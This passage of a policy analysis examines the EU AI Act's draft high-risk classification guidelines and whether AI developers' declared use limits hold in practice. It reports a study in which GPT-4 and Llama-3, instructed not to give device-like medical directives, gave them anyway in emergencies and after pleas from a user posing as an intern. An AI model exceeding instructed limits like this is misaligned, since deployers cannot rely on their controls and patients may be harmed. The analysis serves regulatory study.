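The case is harder if the website describes the assistant only in general terms. The marketing does not promote hiring, so it does not contradict the terms. But the Commission asks for coherence across *all* materials, and one clause that few customers read is hardly a "consistent" limit when the brochure offers help with everything. The assistant is probably still high-risk, though the seller could reasonably argue otherwise.

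The consistent seller puts the same specific limits in its manual, brochure, contract and sign-up page. Its assistant also refuses to rank applicants and offers to draft the job advertisement instead. This assistant is not high-risk under paragraph 12. The refusals aren't strictly necessary, but they make it harder for an authority to argue that the exclusion is a formality. A user getting round them doesn't make the assistant high-risk, because the test is how the seller presents it.

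The sellers would have fared differently under the 2022 proposals:

| Seller | Council's 2022 draft | OpenAI's substitute | Paragraph 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Not exempt | Not exempt | High-risk |
| Exclusion only in its terms | Exempt, unless it has sufficient reason to expect misuse | Exempt only if it also looks for misuse and acts on it | High-risk if its marketing promotes the use, and probably even if not |
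| Consistent limits and refusals | Doubtful, since building refusals suggests that it expects misuse | Exempt if it also repeats its misuse assessments | Not high-risk |

The bottom row illustrates OpenAI's objection. Under the Council's draft, the most careful seller could have had a weaker claim to the exemption than a careless one. Paragraph 12 avoids this problem because a provider does not lose its exclusion by discovering that some customers ignore it. But unlike OpenAI's substitute, paragraph 12 does not require a provider to look for misuse.

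The silent seller might try to pass its duties on to a customer that uses the assistant for hiring. A customer that changes the system's purpose becomes the provider only if the system "has not been classified as high-risk" before. A seller that had wrongly classified its assistant as low-risk could claim that the assistant met this condition, so the customer had taken over the seller's duties. The Commission should rule this out in its separate guidelines on Article 25 by stating that the correct classification counts, not the one the seller chose.

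A company that wants customers in recruitment could sell a general edition that consistently excludes hiring, and a separate recruitment edition that has gone through a conformity assessment. Both could run on the same model. The company could then serve recruiters without assessing all 22 uses, but its sales staff would have to stop offering them the cheaper general edition.

### Purpose or capability?

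BSA argues that paragraph 12 replaces the Act's test of purpose with a test of capability. It says that no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system, because such a system can serve many purposes. It concludes that if providers must block all these uses to avoid the high-risk classification, every general-purpose system will be high-risk. In its reply to the Commission's consultation, BSA wrote that the draft would "effectively eliminate" general-purpose systems as a category.

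BSA is right that nobody can block every high-risk use. But it describes paragraph 12 as requiring a provider to "prevent" these uses, whereas the Commission wrote "limit" and "exclude". A provider can exclude a use in writing without being able to prevent it, just as a manufacturer can state that a ladder is not for use as a bridge. An assistant whose seller consistently excludes high-risk uses is not high-risk, even though it is still a general-purpose system and can still rank CVs if someone tricks it.

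BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. The Commission would lose little by agreeing, because the main rule would still cover a broadly marketed assistant without consistent limits. For the same reason, the deletion would change less than BSA seems to hope, but it would stop an authority from treating a system as high-risk solely because it is capable of high-risk uses.

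BSA also asked for examples of contracts and documentation that limit high-risk uses "consistently". The request is reasonable, and the most useful example would be one based on the terms-only seller with neutral marketing. BSA's own suggestion is too lenient because it would exempt any system presented as general-purpose and clearly described as not specifically developed for particular high-risk uses. "Not specifically developed for hiring" is true of nearly every chat assistant and does not prohibit using it for hiring. The silent seller could add those words to its brochure and change nothing else.

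BSA similarly asked that, for regulated products, a statement in a contract or in the product documentation be enough to show that an AI system is not meant to perform a safety function. A written exclusion is more convincing there than for a chat assistant used at work, whose users may never see its terms. The customer for a regulated product's AI system is often a manufacturer that has to assess its own machine anyway and is likely to read a supplier's documents.

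Other business groups share BSA's concern about paragraph 12. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that they fear legal uncertainty and a high-risk category that covers too many systems, including general-purpose AI. Their fear has some basis, since Wilson Sonsini concluded from the draft's more than 130 pages of examples that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly.

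In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, Abel Dantas defends the paragraph. Dantas represents the Portuguese technology cooperative coop.tech on the AI Act Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission technical advice and has roughly 180 members, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. Dantas argues that the paragraph makes a capable system high-risk only if its provider presents it as able to do anything and does not genuinely limit the high-risk uses, and that the industry is attacking a different rule, which the Commission did not write. Dantas also rejects the claim that providers cannot impose such limits, since they already train their models to refuse requests for bomb-making or bioweapon instructions.

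This comparison proves that limits are possible but makes them look easier to set than they are. A request for bomb-making instructions can often be recognised from its wording. A request to compare a CV with a job advertisement may look the same whether it comes from a candidate or a recruiter, and only the recruiter's use is high-risk. A strict rule would turn away candidates, and a lenient one would let through recruiters who submit one CV at a time. Refusing to rank fifty CVs is easier, because few candidates would ask for that.

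Dantas and BSA both treat the question partly as one of technical control, but paragraph 12 is about presentation. As worded, it would let a company write excellent limits in every document, build no refusals into its system, and stay out of the high-risk class. That should reassure BSA, but it is a gap in the draft for anyone who shares Dantas's wish for "a real exclusion". How much the gap matters depends on whether customers obey written limits.

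Dantas thinks providers have better arguments than the one from capability. They could argue that a particular use should not be high-risk, or that the rules make their models less useful. Careful use of AI might, for example, make exam marking fairer. The Act provides for this debate, because the Commission can remove uses from Annex III if they meet the conditions in Article 7. If providers lose the debate, Dantas would let them meet the requirements for the high-risk uses alone, accept the high-risk classification for the whole product, or sell a version that excludes those uses.

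### Replies from civil society and regulators

Civil-society groups have focused more on what happens after the sale than on the seller's exclusion. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* summarises the response of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation. CDT Europe notes that general-purpose models may become high-risk in deployment even if the original provider did not intend this, and asks the Commission to specify when a deployer that changes the purpose takes on a provider's duties. It also objects to examples in the draft where human oversight seems to take a system out of the high-risk class, because people tend to rely too heavily on software output.

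The request about deployers matters for exclusions because the harder it is for a customer to become the provider, the more often a valid exclusion will leave nobody responsible for the assessment.

Another concern is that, under the Commission's draft, providers decide whether their own systems have a high-risk purpose, and national market surveillance authorities supervise that decision. An authority would have to read the brochure, the terms and the manual together to find a contradiction. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other groups urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what AI companies declare about themselves. The letter was about the most capable models, but checking an exclusion against the seller's advertising would take much less expertise than checking safety tests on those models.

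Regulators appear to have said almost nothing publicly about paragraph 12. Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) announced the draft and explained its aims in a neutral notice, *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Providers therefore do not know how strictly a national authority would apply the word "consistently", or whether authorities in different countries would agree.

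### Whether the guidelines are final

The Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidelines by early December 2026, and the May wording of paragraph 12 is still the latest published. After the consultation closed on 23 July, the Commission still had to consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November covers recent developments, including a board meeting on 18 November, but does not report that the guidelines were adopted.

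The separate guidelines on transparency for AI-generated content are further along than the high-risk guidelines. The Commission approved their content on 20 July (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission has promised to adopt the high-risk guidelines by the end of the year.

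Paragraph 12 would not become law even if the guidelines were adopted. The Commission acknowledges in the draft that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Freshfields still expects them to shape market practice and what supervisors look for. A seller that ignored them would have to be ready to defend its own reading of the Act.

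A seller that promises "every task" without mentioning high-risk uses could argue in court that the phrase is too general to meet the Act's definition of intended purpose, which refers to a use and a "specific context" that the provider has specified. It could add that lawmakers expected some general-purpose systems not to be high-risk, because Article 25 covers customers who turn such systems into high-risk ones. An authority could answer that a company that promises every task to win customers has promised hiring too, and that Article 25 still applies to systems whose makers did set limits. The authority's answer seems stronger against a company that advertises to employers than against the maker of a homework assistant for teenagers. Nobody would sensibly understand a homework assistant as an offer to screen job applicants, even if its terms never mention hiring.

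## Whether downstream companies respect declared limits

A written limit helps job applicants only if it changes how their applications are handled. The developer has to publish the limit and make it specific enough to follow, and the company that builds on the model has to read it and apply the mitigations. If each step independently succeeded 80% of the time, all four would succeed in about 41% of cases. Enforcement could correct some of the remaining failures if someone notices the breach.

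### What developers publish

The broadest evidence on publication comes from an annual index of how much AI developers disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but the test had also become harder, with 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30% (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

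Four groups of indicators bear on declared limits:

| Topic | Average score | What the indicators cover |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | Who may use the model and for what, how the company enforces this, and regional differences |
| Downstream mitigations | 75% | Protection against attacks, detection of AI-generated content, guidance on responsible use |
| Usage data | 25% | How much people use the model, where and for what |
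| Impact | 29% | Which products, businesses and governments use it |

All 13 companies meet two of the five indicators on usage policy by stating who may use their models and which uses they forbid. On the other three, which cover enforcement and regional differences, the companies together earned just under half the available points, and only Anthropic earned them all.

Companies sometimes stop disclosing a limit when they release a new model. Meta listed unqualified medical advice among the restricted behaviours of Llama 2, but Wan and colleagues found no similar disclosure for Llama 4. OpenAI described warnings, suspensions and bans in its documentation for GPT-4, but said much less about enforcement in the equivalent document for o3, a later model.

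The 75% score for mitigations is less encouraging than it looks. Much of that group concerns attacks on the model, so a developer could earn every point without suggesting that an examiner re-mark doubtful scripts. Only three of the 13 companies published tests of whether their own models' mitigations worked.

IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, scored 80% and 100% on usage data, yet both said they lacked information about how customers used their models. The index awards a point to a company that admits it lacks the information and names who has it, so IBM and Writer may have earned some of their points this way.

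An older study covers the many smaller developers that the index leaves out. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently. They most often left out the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact, so a company choosing a model often couldn't learn from the card where the model failed.

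### What three usage policies allow

The usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are much less specific than a declaration of uses would be. The versions in force at the end of 2025 had these rules:

| | Hiring | Education | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (October 2025) | No automated high-stakes decisions without human review | Same rule; also forbids academic dishonesty | No tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved |
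| **Anthropic** (September 2025) | Allowed if a qualified professional reviews the decision and the company discloses its use of AI | Same conditions for admissions, language and professional exams | Same conditions; general wellness advice is exempt |
| **Google** (December 2024) | No automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights without human supervision | Not among the policy's examples, though the general rule may apply | Same rule as for hiring |

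None of the three policies forbids using AI in hiring. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists twelve headings beginning with "Do Not" from an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, then one called "High-Risk Use Case Requirements", which covers hiring. Requirements like these restrict hiring uses without excluding them, so they would probably not keep a broadly marketed assistant out of the high-risk class under the Commission's draft guidelines.

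The policies also leave open whether reading only the AI's shortlist counts as human review. An office manager who asks an assistant for the ten best bookkeepers out of 200 will read those ten CVs before inviting anyone. OpenAI might call that human review and Google might call it human supervision, but nobody has looked at the 190 people the assistant rejected. Anthropic's wording is stricter and requires a qualified professional to review the decision before it is final. However, Anthropic said in 2025 that its conditions apply only when the output reaches consumers, not businesses. A CV-screening tool sends its ranking to a recruiter, so its maker could argue that the conditions don't apply.

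Anthropic's policy has a similar gap for marking. Its conditions clearly apply to a company that scores professional exams with Claude and probably don't apply to one that marks history homework, but the policy doesn't include information on how accurately Claude marks either.

### Whether anyone reads them

Documentation may affect which model people choose. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found that adding them was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. But downloads do not show whether anyone followed the advice in the cards.

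The transparency index is weaker evidence. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of the model's risks. That is plausible, but the first group is very small, and one of its members, Amazon, scored only 39. A customer's purchasing department might also ask for the documents and never show them to the engineers.

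A provider could test this with its own customers. It could send half of them a link to the declaration and require the other half to confirm each condition before getting access. After three months, an outside auditor would check whether the finished products met the conditions. If requiring confirmation raised compliance from 40% to 55%, a study of about 350 companies would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

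### Applying the mitigations

Some companies build recommended safeguards into their products. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital system that uses Claude to summarise a patient's condition for specialists. Its standing instructions forbid Claude from stating a diagnosis. They also require every summary to carry the label "AI-generated decision support summary, physician review required", placed so that it remains when a doctor copies the text into handover notes.

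This is more careful than a warning in the terms of service, but the same instructions call for Claude to give "a concrete recommended action". A doctor in a hurry might follow the recommendation without reviewing it, despite the label. We also can't tell from one example how common such safeguards are.

A model may exceed a declared limit even when instructed to stay within it. In the United States, software that supports doctors' decisions can count as a medical device if it gives a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment, or if doctors use it in emergencies, when they have no time to check its reasoning. Most general models come with a disclaimer that they are not for medical advice, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate them as devices. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested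 whether two such models would avoid giving the kind of support that counts as a device.

The researchers told GPT-4 and Llama-3 that they had no FDA authorisation and must not give specific directives, especially in emergencies. In each of five clinical settings, they asked each model about preventive care, then about an emergency such as sepsis or a stroke, and then pleaded for help while posing as an overwhelmed intern. They ran each sequence five times, which gave 25 answers per model to each kind of request. They then repeated the experiment with 48 examples of permitted and forbidden output added to the instructions.

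| Request | GPT-4: device-like answers | Llama-3: device-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern, basic instructions | 80% | 36% |
| Plea from the intern, 48 examples added | 68% | 76% |

The examples did not change the overall emergency figures. After the intern's plea, they reduced GPT-4's device-like answers from 20 to 17 out of 25 but increased Llama-3's from 9 to 19. A company could not have assumed that a model would follow longer instructions better.

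Llama-3's final answers on preventive care contained no device-like advice, but in four cases it began to give such advice, then replaced the text with an apology and a refusal. A filter appears to have caused this, and it may have enforced the limit more reliably than the instructions did.

The study is evidence that a company should test its instructions before relying on them, but its models date from 2024, so the percentages don't show how current models behave. It also tested only one kind of mitigation. The maker of a medical product could instead use separate software to detect emergencies and show a fixed message with the ambulance number, without letting the model answer.

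Breaking the rule was not always harmful. Telling a bystander to give naloxone for an opioid overdose counts as device-like, but it could save a life. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to accept because their table of selected recommendations lists aspirin as Llama-3's advice for both anaphylaxis and an opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither.

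Patients who ask a chatbot directly may never see the disclaimer. EMARKETER, a market research firm, describes a study in which 1% of AI answers to medical questions in 2025 carried a warning, down from 26% in 2022. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a warning, so some answers without one may still have been cautious. But a limit stated only in the terms of service is unlikely to influence someone typing in their symptoms.

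*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a literature review, notes that the public increasingly uses general models for health decisions despite the models' disclaimers that they are not for clinical use. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, a patient safety non-profit, ranked misuse of AI chatbots first among its health technology hazards for 2026. The ranking reflects expert judgement rather than a count of injuries.

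Sometimes the developer itself moves towards a use it has disclaimed. Martin and Peile (2026) argue that the intended use of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health includes diagnosing symptoms and referring people for care, so the FDA should treat it as a medical device. If they are right, a user who asks it for a diagnosis is using it as intended.

### Enforcement on the provider's own servers

A provider that runs the model itself can enforce its limits by asking customers what they plan to build before giving them access, training the model to refuse certain requests, and monitoring for patterns such as hundreds of CVs arriving every hour. Anthropic's policy also covers products that other companies build on its models. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, Anthropic can block, slow down or permanently end a customer's access.

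These controls work best when the request itself is forbidden. All three hiring policies depend instead on whether a person reviews the result. That review happens in the recruiter's office, so the provider can see a request to rank fifty CVs but cannot tell whether anyone will read the rejected ones.

Rare violations are also hard to find without accusing innocent customers. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 breaks the hiring rule, and a monitoring program catches 90% of these violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. In a million conversations, it would find 90 of the 100 violations and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. The provider would need to have people examine the flagged conversations or ask customers for evidence of their review process.

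Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It had banned 1.45 million in the previous six months. More users, more automated sign-ups or better detection could each explain the almost eightfold increase, but the totals alone are not enough to determine which did.

Anthropic's totals of banned accounts also don't show whether customers respect limits on hiring. They include accounts banned for breaking the terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported region, and Anthropic doesn't break them down by rule or type of customer. Anywhere from none to thousands of the banned accounts might have belonged to companies that screened applicants without review.

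Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. This rate is a poor estimate of the share of bans that were mistaken, because there were only about 3.5% as many appeals as bans. A business whose product has stopped working has more reason to appeal than someone with a free account, who may just open another.

Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child abuse material to the US clearing house for such cases in the same six months, and 12,614 of them came from matching files against digital fingerprints of known material. This method could not identify an improper CV ranking, because the same list of names might be acceptable in one company and a breach in another.

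The company also publishes accounts of individual cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists two from 2025, both about people who tried to exploit Claude for malicious purposes. An employer that skips the human review is more likely to be careless than malicious, so these accounts would probably not cover it. The institute also describes an agreement among Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. That agreement probably would not stop an employer banned by one provider from moving to another.

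A detection rate would be more informative than the number of bans. With the provider's permission, researchers could open 200 business accounts and use 100 of them to break a hiring rule with invented CVs. They would record how many of these the provider caught, how long it took, and how many of the other 100 it banned by mistake. The provider's monitoring staff should not know which accounts belong to the study.

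### When customers can download the model

A developer loses nearly all of these controls when it releases a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. A company can then run the model on its own computers, where the developer can't monitor its use or cut off its access. The company can also remove filters and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The developer may still be able to sue for breach of the licence, but only if it finds out about the breach.

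A fully open-source licence cannot forbid uses that the developer has declared unsafe. The Open Source Initiative's definition, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces, rules out discrimination against "fields of endeavor", so a licence that forbids use in hiring does not qualify. The developer can still advise against that use in the documentation, or choose a more restrictive licence and give up the open-source label.

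Downloadable models are also realistic alternatives to closed ones. Mozilla, which favours open models, puts them about four months behind the best closed models. Ranking CVs does not require the most capable model, so a company that lost access to a closed model could probably switch to a downloadable one at once.

Developers of downloadable models also tend to give their customers less help. On the index's indicators for downstream mitigations, the five developers that released their main model's weights averaged 64%, while the eight that did not averaged about 83%. Much of that gap comes from DeepSeek, which scored zero. Two of the five, IBM and AI21 Labs, scored 100%.

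Some control over open models remains because many companies rent them from a cloud provider instead of running them themselves. The provider can monitor these companies and end their access, though under its own rules. A developer can also keep control for a while by offering a model through its own servers before releasing the weights, one of the measures in the survey by Uuk and colleagues. It could use that time to learn which risky uses customers attempt, and add them to the declaration while it can still reach every user.

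After the release, the most practical check is to test the finished product. A market surveillance authority could buy 50 CV screeners, submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break, and try to retrieve a rejected applicant. It could then ask each maker which model it used and compare the product with that model's documentation. This would show how many makers had applied the recommended mitigations, regardless of whether they rented or downloaded the model.
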